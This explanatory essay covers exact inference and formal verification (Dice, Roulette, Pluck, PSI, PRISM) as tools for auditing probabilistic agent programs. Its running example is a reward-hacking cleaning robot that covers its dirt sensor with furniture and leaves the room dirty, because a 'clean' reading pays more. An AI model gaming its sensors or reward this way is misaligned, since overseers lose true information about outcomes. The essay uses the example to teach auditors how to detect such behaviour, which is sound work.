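# Exact inference and formal verification as tools for auditing probabilistic programs

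## What a probabilistic program implies and what an auditor asks of it

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and may condition on observations, so it defines a probability distribution rather than a single output. Statisticians write such programs to describe how data arise, engineers to describe networks and machines that sometimes fail, and researchers in artificial intelligence to describe agents, which hold beliefs about their surroundings and choose actions in pursuit of a goal. This form helps anyone who has to check an agent, because a person can read the agent's beliefs and goal in the code. The agent's behaviour also follows from the code, but working it out takes a calculation that nobody can do by eye except for the smallest programs.

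Exact inference and formal verification are ways to work out by machine what a probabilistic program implies. Exact inference computes the distribution that a program defines, with no sampling error. Formal verification establishes that a program or mathematical model has a precisely stated property, either by a calculation over all its states (model checking) or by a proof. An auditor is anyone who wants to know what an agent program will do before it acts.

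### Random choices and observations

Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt a definition on which a probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two additions. It can draw values at random, and it can condition on observed values. A tiny example from *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) has both:

```
c1 = flip 0.5
c2 = flip 0.5
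observe (c1 or c2)
return (c1, c2)
```

The expression `flip 0.5` is true with probability 0.5, like a fair coin. Without the `observe` line, the program would have four equally likely results. That line excludes the run in which both coins are false. The other three runs each have probability 1/4, for a total of 3/4, and dividing by that total gives each a probability of 1/3. Conditioning means keeping the runs in which a stated fact holds and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The number 1/3 does not appear in the code and has to be calculated, even in this small example.

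An `observe` statement can also be read as a procedure, rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly and discards every run that contradicts the observation. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) uses a program that throws two dice and conditions on a sum of 8. Five of the 36 possible throws have that sum, so the first die shows 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/5 each. Rejection sampling defines the right answer, but it discards 31 of every 36 runs on average, and it needs many more runs for each one it keeps when the observed fact is unlikely.

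Conditioning works for unknown quantities as well as for hidden events. Suppose a coin's bias could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Before any toss, the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 is 0.3. After one toss that lands heads, it is 0.51 by Bayes' rule, which divides the joint probability of the bias and the toss by the overall probability of the toss. Van de Meent and colleagues call a question of this kind a query. The overall probability of the toss is an integral over all possible biases, which has a closed form in this example, but in general such integrals do not.

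Continuous measurements also cause a problem because any exact value, such as a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, has probability zero, so the filter would discard every run. Gen, Pyro, Stan and other major languages therefore weight each run by a probability density instead. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) shows cases where this produces ill-defined programs and results that disagree with statistical theory. An auditor who gets an exact answer from such a program should first check what `observe` means in that language.

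### Chance over time, and choice

A program that runs once and stops is enough for coins and dice. For something that acts again and again, the standard description is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Suppose a robot tries to clean a room and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8:

```
dirty -> clean with probability 0.8, dirty with probability 0.2
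clean -> clean with probability 1
```

The probability that the room is still dirty after three attempts is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the robot needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average.

If the robot can also wait, which leaves a dirty room dirty, the chain becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), where an action selects the probabilities at each step. The probability that a dirty room eventually becomes clean then depends on the policy, a rule that fixes the action in each situation. It is 1 if the robot always cleans and 0 if it always waits.

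An agent program also has a goal. Its world model gives the probabilities of what follows each action, its utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and its decision rule picks the action. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which means picking the policy with the highest average utility. Some programs instead condition on success or high reward, and *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) points out that this can yield different behaviour.

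*Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation* (Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen, 2025) introduces dappl, a small language for programs whose agents maximise expected utility. It has `flip` for chance, `choose` for a decision, `reward` for utility and `observe` for evidence. The paper's introductory example is a program that decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10%. The reward is 10 for having the umbrella in the rain, −5 for carrying it in dry weather and −100 for being caught in the rain without it. Taking the umbrella is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 on average, and leaving it is worth 0.1 × (−100) = −10. The maximum expected utility (MEU), the highest average that any policy achieves, is −3.5. Adding one line that observes rain changes the two values to 10 and −100. Taking the umbrella is still the best action in this case, but the MEU rises by 13.5 to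 10, even though the added line mentions neither the umbrella nor the rewards.

### A robot, a sensor and some furniture

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. Such a robot might switch off its vision, or cover messes with something it cannot see through. The paper calls this reward hacking, an easy solution that formally maximises the designer's objective but perverts its intent.

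A version small enough to work out by hand goes as follows. The room starts dirty. The robot can clean it, or it can push furniture over the dirt sensor. In a notation close to dappl's:

```
choose [clean, cover]
| clean -> room_clean = flip 0.8
           reads_clean = if room_clean then flip 0.9 else flip 0.1
| cover -> room_clean = false
           reads_clean = flip 0.95
if reads_clean then reward 1 else reward 0
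```

A reviewer reading the program line by line would find nothing to object to. Cleaning succeeds four times in five and the sensor is right nine times in ten, both realistic estimates. Furniture over the sensor usually makes it read "clean", and a world model that left this out would be less accurate. The program rewards a "clean" reading because the robot has only the sensor to go by.

But the values of the two actions are:

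- cleaning: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74
- covering: 0.95

An agent that maximises expected utility always covers the sensor and leaves the room dirty. This result doesn't appear in any single line of the program, because it comes from comparing sums that depend on several lines. Making the robot better at cleaning doesn't change its choice. If cleaning succeeds with probability q instead of 0.8, its expected utility is 0.1 + 0.8q, which is 0.9 for a perfect cleaner and still below the 0.95 for covering the sensor. A penalty for moving furniture does work if it exceeds 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21. A penalty of 0.1 would make the code look safer, but the robot would still cover the sensor.

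If the robot cleans, the posterior probability that the room is clean, given that the sensor reads "clean", is 0.72/0.74, or about 97%. If it covers, the probability is zero. The reading is therefore good evidence about the room as long as the robot has no reason to tamper with the reading.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes the mismatch in a general form, using another cleaning robot, which chooses which of three rooms to clean. In that setting, a stand-in reward can be hacked exactly when it ranks some pair of courses of action in the opposite order from the true reward. The sensor example fits this pattern because cleaning scores higher than covering the sensor when measured by clean rooms (0.8 against 0) but lower when measured by the sensor's readings (0.74 against 0.95).

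### Four questions for an auditor

Four questions cover most of what an auditor would want to know about such a program, and each has a formal version that a tool can work on. Some of the notation below comes from PRISM, a long-established probabilistic model checker, where `P` means probability, `R` means expected reward and `F` means "eventually".

| Question | Formal version | Answer for the robot |
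|---|---|---|
| How likely is an event? | `P=? [ F event ]` | "Reads clean, room dirty": 0.02 if it cleans, 0.95 if it covers |
| What is a given policy worth on average? | EU(π), the expected utility of policy π; `R=?` | 0.74 for cleaning, 0.95 for covering |
| Which action is best? | MEU, the maximum of EU(π) over all π; `Rmax=?` | Cover, worth 0.95 |
| Does a property hold for all inputs or parameters? | For every v in a region R, the program with values v satisfies φ | Cleaning earns less than covering for every q from 0 to 1 |

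An auditor who does not want to rely on the agent's goals at all can ask a stronger form of the probability question. According to PRISM's manual page *The P operator*, a bound such as `P<0.05 [ F event ]` holds in an MDP only if the probability meets the bound under every possible policy, and `Pmax=?` returns the worst case. For the robot, the worst-case probability of "reads clean, room dirty" is 0.95, so a 5% limit fails, and the auditor can learn this without seeing the utility function.

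The PRISM manual's page *Reward-based properties* defines the expected reward collected on the way to a target as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it. An auditor who asks for the average cost of finishing a job and gets infinity may therefore be looking at a tiny probability of never finishing rather than a very high cost. PRISM also requires non-negative rewards for nearly all of these queries, so the umbrella program would need rewriting first.

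Of the auditor's questions, whether a property holds for all parameter values differs most from ordinary testing. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys methods for Markov chains whose probabilities are formulas in unknown quantities. One of its examples is a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by tossing two coins, which land heads with unknown probabilities x and y. One face of the die comes up with probability x(1 − y)(1 − x)/(1 − xy), which is 1/6 when both coins are fair. This probability is at most 3/20 whenever x is between 1/10 and 9/10 and y is between 3/4 and 5/6. No number of trials with particular coins could establish this bound, because it covers infinitely many combinations of x and y.

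The same analysis applies to the robot. Let cleaning succeed with probability q, and let the sensor read "clean" in a clean room with probability s. Cleaning is better than covering only if q(s − 0.1) is greater than 0.85. With a perfect sensor, the robot has to succeed in more than 94.4% of its attempts. With perfect cleaning, the sensor has to read "clean" in a clean room more than 95% of the time. This inequality divides robots of this design into those that clean and those that cover, which is more useful to a designer than the result for the single robot above.

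### Why not just run it many times?

The simplest way to find out what a program does is to run it many times and count the outcomes. This works well for the robot, since a hundred runs of each action would almost certainly show that covering earns more. It works because somebody thought to try covering, and because 0.74 and 0.95 are far apart.

Suppose instead that only one room in a million has furniture within reach of the sensor, and that the robot covers the sensor in those rooms and cleans in all the others. The chance of never seeing it cover the sensor in n runs, each in a random room, is (1 − 0.000001)^n, so an auditor needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. An auditor who stops after 10,000 runs without seeing it can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is three hundred times the true rate. An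 exact calculation includes the rare room as one term in a sum, and computing that term takes no more work because its probability is small.

Estimating the probability of a rare event takes many more runs than observing the event once. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, reports that estimating a probability near 1 in 100,000 to within 10% of its value takes about ten million independent runs. By the same arithmetic, a probability near 1 in a million would take about a hundred million runs.

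Statistical model checking estimates a program's probabilities by sampling runs, and attaches a confidence interval to each estimate. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a tool sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, and finds that many tools are not. The usual cause is a textbook interval based on the normal approximation, which is least reliable for rare events. If no run shows the event, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which can be mistaken for a proof of safety. The Okamoto bound, a sound alternative, requires 18,445 runs to estimate any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, however large the program. This independence from program size is the great strength of sampling, and the paper notes that sampling easily beats exhaustive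 tools in competitions where a statistical guarantee is good enough. But estimating a probability to within one in a million by the same bound would take nearly two trillion runs.

A one-in-a-million failure matters more the more often the program runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models now serve so many requests that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent in deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by trying to bound the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure, since testers cannot list every kind beforehand. Such statistical bounds may be the best available for systems that nobody can write as a compact program.

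Some audit questions are hard to answer by sampling, no matter how many runs the auditor does. Each simulation needs a fixed policy, so finding the worst case over all policies also requires a search over policies. Testing particular values of q can refute a claim about all values of q but cannot prove it.

### Inference, model checking and proof

Tools for exact answers differ in what the user has to supply and in what comes back.

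An exact inference system needs only the program, so the auditor doesn't have to start with a hypothesis. Dice, a language from Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein's *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020), accepts programs with finitely many outcomes, including those with `observe` statements. It returns the whole output distribution, and the auditor can read any probability from it. In one of the paper's examples, a program makes three coin flips, and the bias of each later flip depends on the previous result. The last flip is true with probability 0.471, which is the sum of the probabilities of the four paths that lead to that result. The language is restricted, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of random choices.

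A probabilistic model checker takes a model, such as a Markov chain or an MDP, and a formula about how the system behaves over time. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives typical examples of what these formulas check, such as whether the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02. The checker returns a yes or no, or a number, and for an MDP it often also returns a policy that achieves the number. The auditor has to choose the formula carefully, because a correct answer that the robot will eventually produce a "clean" reading gives no information about the state of the furniture.

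A deductive verifier needs the most from its user. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier of the same name that takes a program, a specification and hints for the proof. The main hint is an invariant for each loop, a quantity that bounds the expected result at every pass. The verifier reports that the property holds, gives a counterexample, or returns "unknown". It handles the probability of an event as an expected value, the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. With this extra work, a proof can cover programs with infinitely many states and whole families of inputs at once. One of the paper's examples is a protocol that sends packets over a noisy channel and retries each one up to a limit. The specification bounds the failure probability by a formula in the number of packets and the retry limit, whereas a calculation for fixed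 settings would give a single figure. A failed proof may only mean that the user chose a poor invariant.

Whichever tool an auditor uses, the result describes the program rather than the world. PRISM's manual describes its method as the construction and analysis of a precise mathematical model of a system, and van de Meent and colleagues call a model "a stand-in, an imposter". In biology, where the mechanisms are often poorly understood, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe model checking as a way to test a hypothesis. They cite a study of a cell-signalling pathway whose computed results researchers later validated against laboratory experiments.

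Suppose that furniture over the robot's real sensor makes it read "clean" only half the time. Every exact tool will still correctly return 0.95 for covering, because that is the number in the code. If the robot decides by this program, it will still cover the sensor, since its choice depends on the same number. The audit would then have predicted the action correctly but the reward wrongly. If the robot runs some other program, the audit has predicted neither its action nor its reward.

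## Exact inference for programs with finitely many outcomes

A program with 40 coin flips can run in as many as 2^40 ways, or about a trillion. Several systems compute an exact answer by adding up the probabilities of all those runs, but every extra flip can double the work. Dice translates the program into a Boolean formula, stores the formula as a graph in which repeated parts appear only once, and calculates the same answer on the graph without going through the runs one at a time.

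The cleaning robot is small enough to follow through every stage. Suppose it has chosen to clean, and its sensor now reads "clean". In Dice's notation, with the flips numbered for reference, the program is:

```
let room_clean  = flip1 0.8 in
let reads_clean = if room_clean then flip2 0.9 else flip3 0.1 in
let seen        = observe reads_clean in
room_clean
```

The answer should be the probability that the room is clean given the reading, which came to 0.72/0.74, or about 97%, by hand.

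### From program to formula

Dice creates one Boolean variable for each flip, here f1, f2 and f3, and keeps the probabilities in a separate table of weights. The variable f1 has weight 0.8 when true and 0.2 when false. For f2 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and for f3 they are 0.1 and 0.9. Dice then turns each line into a formula, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

- `room_clean` becomes f1.
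- `reads_clean` becomes (room_clean ∧ f2) ∨ (¬room_clean ∧ f3), by a general rule for `if`. Putting f1 in place of room_clean gives (f1 ∧ f2) ∨ (¬f1 ∧ f3).
- The `observe` line always returns true, so it adds nothing to the result. Dice copies the observed condition into a second formula, the accepting formula γ, which is true for exactly those runs that satisfy every observation. Here γ = (f1 ∧ f2) ∨ (¬f1 ∧ f3).
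- The last line gives the formula for the result, φ = f1.

The second formula is needed because an observation can change probabilities elsewhere in the program. Holtzen and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a Boolean x, observes that either x or a fair coin is true, and always returns true. If a caller passes in an x that is true with probability 0.1, calling the function raises that probability to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18, because half of the runs with a false x fail the observation. A reviewer who skipped the function because its output is constant would get the caller's probability for x wrong.

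What remains is weighted model counting. A model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes the formula true. Its weight is the product of the weights of its parts, and the weighted model count (WMC) is the sum over all models. The accepting formula has four:

| f1 (room clean) | f2 | f3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 |
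| true | true | false | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 |
| false | true | true | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 |
| false | false | true | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 |

The total weight is WMC(γ) = 0.74. The two models in which the room is clean give WMC(φ ∧ γ) = 0.72, so the posterior is 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973. Holtzen and colleagues prove that WMC(φ ∧ γ)/WMC(γ) equals the posterior for every Dice program.

If the observations contradict the program, WMC(γ) is zero, and Dice's definitions set every probability to zero. A reported failure probability of zero may therefore result from an impossible observation, so an auditor should first check that WMC(γ) is not zero.

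### From formula to diagram

So far the translation has saved no work, since listing the models of a formula is as slow as listing the runs of a program. The saving comes from storing the formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD). Each node of a BDD tests one variable and has two exits, one for true and one for false, and every route ends at T (the formula is true) or F (it is false). The diagram for γ has three nodes:

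```
f1:  true -> f2    false -> f3
f2:  true -> T     false -> F
f3:  true -> T     false -> F
```

Dice reads the count off in one pass from the bottom up. T is worth 1 and F is worth 0. The value of a node is the value at its true exit times the variable's true weight, plus the value at its false exit times the false weight:

- f2: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- f3: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
- f1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

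In the diagram for φ ∧ γ, the false branch of f1 leads directly to F, so the top node has the value 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The pass visits each node once, even if many paths go through it.

Three flips are too few to show any sharing. The chain of coin flips mentioned earlier, whose last flip is true with probability 0.471, shows it better. Its first flip x is true with probability 0.1. The second, y, has probability 0.2 or 0.3 depending on x, and the third, z, has probability 0.4 or 0.5 depending on y. Since z depends only on y, x no longer matters once y is known. This property is called conditional independence. The diagram therefore needs just one node for "z when y is true" and one for "z when y is false", and both values of x lead to the same two nodes. The calculation becomes

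0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.471.

The diagram has five nodes, and each further layer adds two. A chain of 20 layers has about a million paths and 39 nodes.

Function calls produce the same kind of sharing, because the rest of the program depends on a call only through its result. Holtzen and colleagues model a small computer network in which a server forwards a packet along one of two routes, one of which occasionally loses it. Three copies of this network in a row contain six flips, which have 64 possible combinations, but the diagram has 8 nodes and grows by a fixed amount with each further copy. Dice compiles the function once and reuses its diagram at each call with fresh variables, so that flips in separate calls are independent.

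### How the diagram blows up

A BDD tests its variables in a fixed order, and a poor order can make the diagram far larger. For example, an alarm company might want the probability that the lock and the camera both fail in at least one of a building's 20 rooms. If the order goes room by room (lock 1, camera 1, lock 2, camera 2, ...), the diagram has 40 nodes. If all the locks come before all the cameras, the diagram needs a separate branch for every possible set of failed locks before it reaches the first camera, and it grows to 2^21 − 2 nodes, about two million.

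A programmer can cause this by accident. Moy, Czenszak and colleagues (2025) report in *Roulette* that Dice and their own language, Roulette, by default order variables in the order the program creates them. One loop over the rooms therefore produces the small diagram, while a loop over the locks followed by a loop over the cameras produces the large one, even though both programs define the same distribution.

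Dense dependence is harder to fix. In the chain of flips, each layer passes a single Boolean to the next, so the diagram needs at most two versions of whatever follows. If 20 Booleans pass between two parts of a program and the later part depends on all of them jointly, the diagram may need 2^20 versions of that part. Combining two diagrams can take time proportional to the product of their sizes, and repeated products grow exponentially. Holtzen and colleagues show that the time becomes proportional to the sum of the sizes when the two diagrams have only one variable in common and the variable order suits them. A diagram can also be small without independence. For example, an "or" of many variables has a small diagram even though its value depends on all of them.

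Integers are hard for the method to handle because Boolean formulas contain no numbers. The 2020 version of Dice gives each possible value its own Boolean. For a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the first flip is true with probability 0.1 and makes the number 0. If it is false, a second flip makes the number 1 with probability 0.4/0.9, and otherwise the number is 2. Adding two numbers between 0 and 255 this way requires grouping 65,536 pairs of values by their sum. In binary, each number has eight digits, and only a carry passes from one digit of the sum to the next. Northeastern University's *Scaling Integer Arithmetic in Probabilistic Programs* summarises work that combines this binary form with BDD-style compilation, and reports that the combination handles much larger integer distributions. Binary helps less with multiplication, because the middle digits of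 a product depend on almost all the digits of both factors.

### The Dice experiments

To see how often real models have the helpful kind of structure, Holtzen and colleagues translated nine Bayesian networks into Dice. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of the variables that influence it. The nine came from a public collection and had served in work such as medical diagnosis and weather forecasting. The task was to compute the distribution of one variable at the edge of the network, within two hours. The main competitor was Psi, a system that represents the distribution as an algebraic expression and simplifies it. Seven of the nine networks give the picture:

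| Network | Parameters | Paths | BDD nodes | Dice | Psi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10 | 1.1 × 10^3 | 28 | 0.013 s | 0.77 s |
| Survey | 21 | 1.3 × 10^4 | 73 | 0.013 s | 2.5 s |
| Alarm | 509 | 1.0 × 10^36 | 1,300 | 0.025 s | over 2 hours |
| Hailfinder | 2,656 | 2.0 × 10^76 | 65,000 | 0.62 s | over 2 hours |
| Pigs | 5,618 | 7.3 × 10^492 | 35 | 0.072 s | over 2 hours |
| Water | 10,000 | 3.2 × 10^54 | 51,000 | 2.6 s | over 2 hours |
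| Munin | 810,000 | 2.1 × 10^1622 | 11,000 | 1.9 s | over 2 hours |

The number of paths through a program is a poor predictor of how hard exact inference will be. Pigs has vastly more paths than Water, but its diagram has 35 nodes while Water's has 51,000, and Dice solves Pigs 36 times faster. An auditor can't tell from a program's length or number of flips whether exact inference is feasible, so the practical test is to try compiling it.

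The choice of tool hardly matters for toy programs. Psi has a dynamic-programming mode for finite programs, which took 10 milliseconds on one small benchmark, compared with 13 for Dice. But that mode timed out on the Alarm network and every larger network tested.

A harder test compared how fast Dice and Ace, a solver that accepts only Bayesian networks, could compute the distribution of every variable at once. Dice was faster on Alarm (0.16 seconds against 0.42) and on two other networks. On Munin, Dice needed 67 minutes and 22 million nodes, while Ace took 3.5 seconds. Holtzen and colleagues conclude that Ace is significantly faster only on Munin. That seems generous to Dice, since their figures also show that Ace was eleven times faster on Pigs and more than five times faster on Water. Dice can handle more than Bayesian networks, but that generality makes it slower on some of them.

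The paper's other examples are closer to ordinary programs. One infers the key of a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by the same amount. Each letter of the encrypted text is an observation. Psi's default method could not handle even one letter, and the time rejection sampling took to collect ten accepted runs grew exponentially with the length of the text. Compiling each function once and reusing the result made Dice about ten times faster on the cipher. On the packet network the gain was modest, and beyond roughly a hundred copies the version without reuse was faster.

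### Roulette and Pluck

Dice has no recursion, no memory that a program can overwrite, and few data types, because its designers had to work out a translation rule for each feature and prove it correct. Moy and colleagues avoid most of this work by building Roulette on Rosette, an existing tool that runs ordinary code on unknown values and records the condition under which each result occurs. For example, a program might flip two fair coins, a and b, and add two numbers: 2 if a is true or 3 if it is false, and 3 if b is true or 4 if it is false. The sum is 5 if both are true, 6 if exactly one is, and 7 if neither is. Rosette merges the two ways of getting 6 into one entry, so the number of entries doesn't grow with the number of paths. Roulette adds weights to the coins, compiles each condition into a BDD, and returns the probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

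Roulette programs can use recursive functions, lists, hash tables and mutable memory, and still produce an exact distribution. One example is an interpreter for a small programming language on a faulty machine, where each read or write of a memory cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting the cell to zero. The interpreted program adds the numbers from 1 to 10. Roulette computes a probability of 0.996107 that the program returns the correct answer, 55, a probability of 0.000199 that it returns 45, and a probability of 0.001996 that it fails to finish within 12 loop steps. An auditor could use the same approach to analyze how an agent program behaves on unreliable hardware, without changing the agent's code.

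Despite this flexibility, Roulette was roughly as fast as the original Dice on the same nine networks, with a limit of one minute. Roulette took 0.6 seconds on Hailfinder and 2.4 on Munin, while Dice took 0.43 and 1.6. On Water, Roulette took 0.2 seconds and Dice took 16, but that gap may be misleading, because the original Dice paper reported only 2.6 seconds for Water, with a diagram of almost the same size. A 2025 build of Dice took 25 seconds on Munin and failed to finish Hailfinder. When one of these tools is a few times faster than another, the machine, the BDD library and the way the program was written probably matter as much as the method.

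Roulette's advantage over enumeration, which lists every path, is much clearer. On the faulty-memory example and a small packet network carrying increasingly long packets, enumeration soon timed out, while Roulette's running time grew roughly with the square of the problem size. Roulette and Dice also showed quadratic growth on a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states with a noisy reading at each step, because they go through the whole diagram built so far at each new step. A specialised algorithm needs only linear time for this model.

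Moy and colleagues acknowledge that good results can require hand-tuning. Their linear running times on chains depend on compiling the chain from back to front, and a programmer sometimes has to create the random variables early to get a good order. An auditor of somebody else's code may therefore have to rewrite the program to make it tractable, and then show that the rewritten program means the same thing.

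Pluck takes a different approach, lazy evaluation, which computes a value only when it is needed. An example on Pluck's website, *Probabilistic Programming with Lazy Inference*, generates random trees. With probability 0.6 the tree is an empty leaf. Otherwise it is a node that holds a random number and two more random trees. The tree can be arbitrarily large, so there is no finite list of outcomes. But Pluck can still compute the exact probability that the tree has fewer than four nodes, 0.855, because it can stop counting at the fourth node. It never has to draw the numbers stored in the nodes, since the count doesn't depend on them. The result can be checked by hand by adding the probabilities of zero, one, two and three nodes, which are 0.6, 0.144, 0.069 and 0.041 after rounding.

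The same site shows that exact inference can handle very rare events. Given that a tree has eight nodes with values between 0 and 10, the probability that its values are in sorted order (so that it forms a binary search tree) is about 1.1 × 10^−13. Random sampling would produce, on average, one sorted tree in about nine trillion such trees. Pluck can compute this probability and also draw samples from the posterior given that the tree is sorted, five of which the site prints. Sampling from the posterior may be more useful to an auditor than the probability, because it produces concrete examples of a failure that testing would almost never find.

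Bowers, Lew and colleagues (2025) compared Pluck with the leading exact and approximate tools on a suite of benchmarks in *Stochastic Lazy Knowledge Compilation for Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs*. They found that lazy compilation can be faster, "sometimes by orders of magnitude", and that for some programs the advantage grows with problem size. Their workshop abstract *Lazy Knowledge Compilation for Discrete PPLs* traces the use of laziness in this field to work from 1997 and notes that most modern systems had dropped it.

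### Asking again with other numbers

The weights play no part in building a BDD. Anyone who has compiled a program can therefore change its probabilities and repeat only the final pass. Write q for the chance that cleaning succeeds, s for the chance that the sensor reads "clean" in a clean room, and r for the same chance in a dirty room. The robot's two diagrams then give

P(room clean | reads clean) = qs / (qs + (1 − q)r).

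With q = 0.8, s = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the posterior is 0.973, as before. If the sensor misreads dirty rooms three times in ten (r = 0.3), the posterior falls to 0.72/0.78, or 0.923. The robot example is small enough to work out on paper, but the procedure is the same for a diagram with 50,000 nodes, where each new set of numbers takes one pass and no recompilation.

Once a program is compiled, new queries are also fast. In the test against Ace, Holtzen and colleagues compiled whole networks, which took under 12 seconds for all of them except Munin, and each further query took milliseconds. Reusing a compiled diagram would work less well with algebraic decision diagrams, a related structure common in probabilistic model checkers, which store numbers at the ends of their paths. These diagrams stay small when many outcomes have equal probability, so a slight change to one parameter can alter their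 size.

An auditor rarely knows a probability exactly, but can still bound a posterior given an interval for each uncertain probability. If all the other weights stay fixed, a weighted model count is a straight-line function of the probability of any one flip. A posterior is a ratio of two such functions, so it either only rises or only falls as that probability moves across an interval, provided the observation stays possible. When several flips have uncertain probabilities, the lowest and highest posteriors therefore occur at combinations of interval end points. Suppose q is between 0.7 and 0.9, s between 0.8 and 0.95, and r between 0.05 and 0.2. Eight passes, one for each combination of end points, show that the posterior lies between 0.903 and 0.994 for every robot whose probabilities fall within these intervals.

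The shortcut of checking only end points fails when one uncertain number controls several flips, as it does when a program calls the same function repeatedly. Two coins with the same unknown bias x land differently with probability 2x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2, in the middle of the range. The auditor can still try many values of x quickly, but this proves nothing about the values not tried. Even when each flip has its own uncertain number, 30 flips give about a billion combinations of end points to check.

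It may be impossible to give even an interval for some probabilities, such as the chance that a visitor leaves furniture near the sensor. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (July 2026) describes a language with both coin flips and unresolved choices, which have no assigned probability, and compiles both into one BDD. The paper therefore treats a program as a set of possible distributions. *noDice* (2026) similarly extends Dice's compilation to programs that combine unresolved choices with observations.

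Changing the structure, for example by adding an action, a sensor or a dependence between variables, requires compiling again. Lazy compilation also limits reuse, because a diagram that contains only the parts required to answer one question may lack those required for the next. *Lazy Arithmetic Circuits* discusses this trade-off for Bayesian networks and proposes a way to get some of the benefits of both lazy compilation and reuse.

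### What the languages leave out

These systems cannot support continuous variables or unbounded discrete ones because they must compile each program to a finite Boolean formula, as *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming* (2025) explains. To model a sensor that reports a continuous temperature in Dice, a programmer has to replace it with one that reports "low", "medium" or "high", and the answer is then exact for the coarser sensor.

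Dice allows only loops with a fixed number of steps, integers with a fixed range, and functions that don't call themselves. Roulette allows recursion if the program is certain to stop. That rules out "flip a coin until it lands heads", which stops with probability 1 but has no limit on how long a run can take. Moy and colleagues get around this for particular questions by rewriting the addition lazily. Pluck supports "many recursive programs", according to its site.

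None of the three systems chooses an agent's actions. To compare cleaning with covering the sensor, an auditor would compile a program for each action and compare the results, which works until there are too many policies. Other systems add utilities to the diagrams so that they can choose actions. In the documentation for *Roulette*, Moy describes the language as a research project under active development, does not guarantee backward compatibility, and recommends that users who need stability fix the exact version. An auditor who wants others to be able to repeat the calculation should also fix the version.

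## Exact inference with continuous variables and unbounded counts

The cleaning robot's sensor returned only "clean" or "dirty". A real sensor would more likely return a number, such as the share of light the floor reflects. Other agent programs contain counts with no natural maximum, such as the number of visitors to a room in a day. Dice can't represent either kind of value, but an exact answer is still possible in many such cases because a short formula can describe infinitely many outcomes. The tools that use such formulas differ in the kind they work with, and each kind excludes some programs.

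### Densities as formulas

PSI accepts a wide range of programs. According to its documentation, *PSI Solver*, the language has eighteen built-in distributions, ordinary arithmetic, arrays and functions. Loops must have a fixed bound. A later version, λPSI, also handles programs that run inference inside other programs.

One of the documentation's examples is a coin whose bias p could be anything between 0 and 1. The program observes heads, tails and heads again, and asks for the distribution of p. PSI builds the answer up as a formula:

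- Before any toss, the density of p is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.
- Each head multiplies the density by p and the tail multiplies it by 1 − p, which gives p²(1 − p).
- The integral of p²(1 − p) from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. This is the probability of the three observations.
- Dividing by 1/12 gives the posterior density, 12p²(1 − p).

Anything else about the bias follows from that formula. For example, the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 is 0.348, up from 0.3 before the tosses.

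The integral is the only step here that isn't routine. Gehr, Misailovic and Vechev (2016) report in *PSI* that their system found precise results for more programs than earlier exact systems did, and that it simplified expressions that Mathematica and Maple could not. But many integrals have no elementary formula. The first example in PSI's documentation takes the larger of two independent draws from a bell curve, and the answer contains one such integral, that of e^(−x²). Standard software can evaluate it to any precision, but larger programs can leave expressions that nobody can evaluate in practice. Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2021), in *SPPL*, ran PSI on their version of the TrueSkill benchmark, and after 42 seconds it returned an expression full of unsolved integrals. In such a case the auditor has a correct formula but no number, and a tool that calculates guaranteed bounds may be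 more useful.

PSI's running time is also hard to predict, because the algebra depends on the numbers in the data. When Saad and colleagues ran the same query about student interviews on ten datasets, PSI took between 64 and 1,890 seconds.

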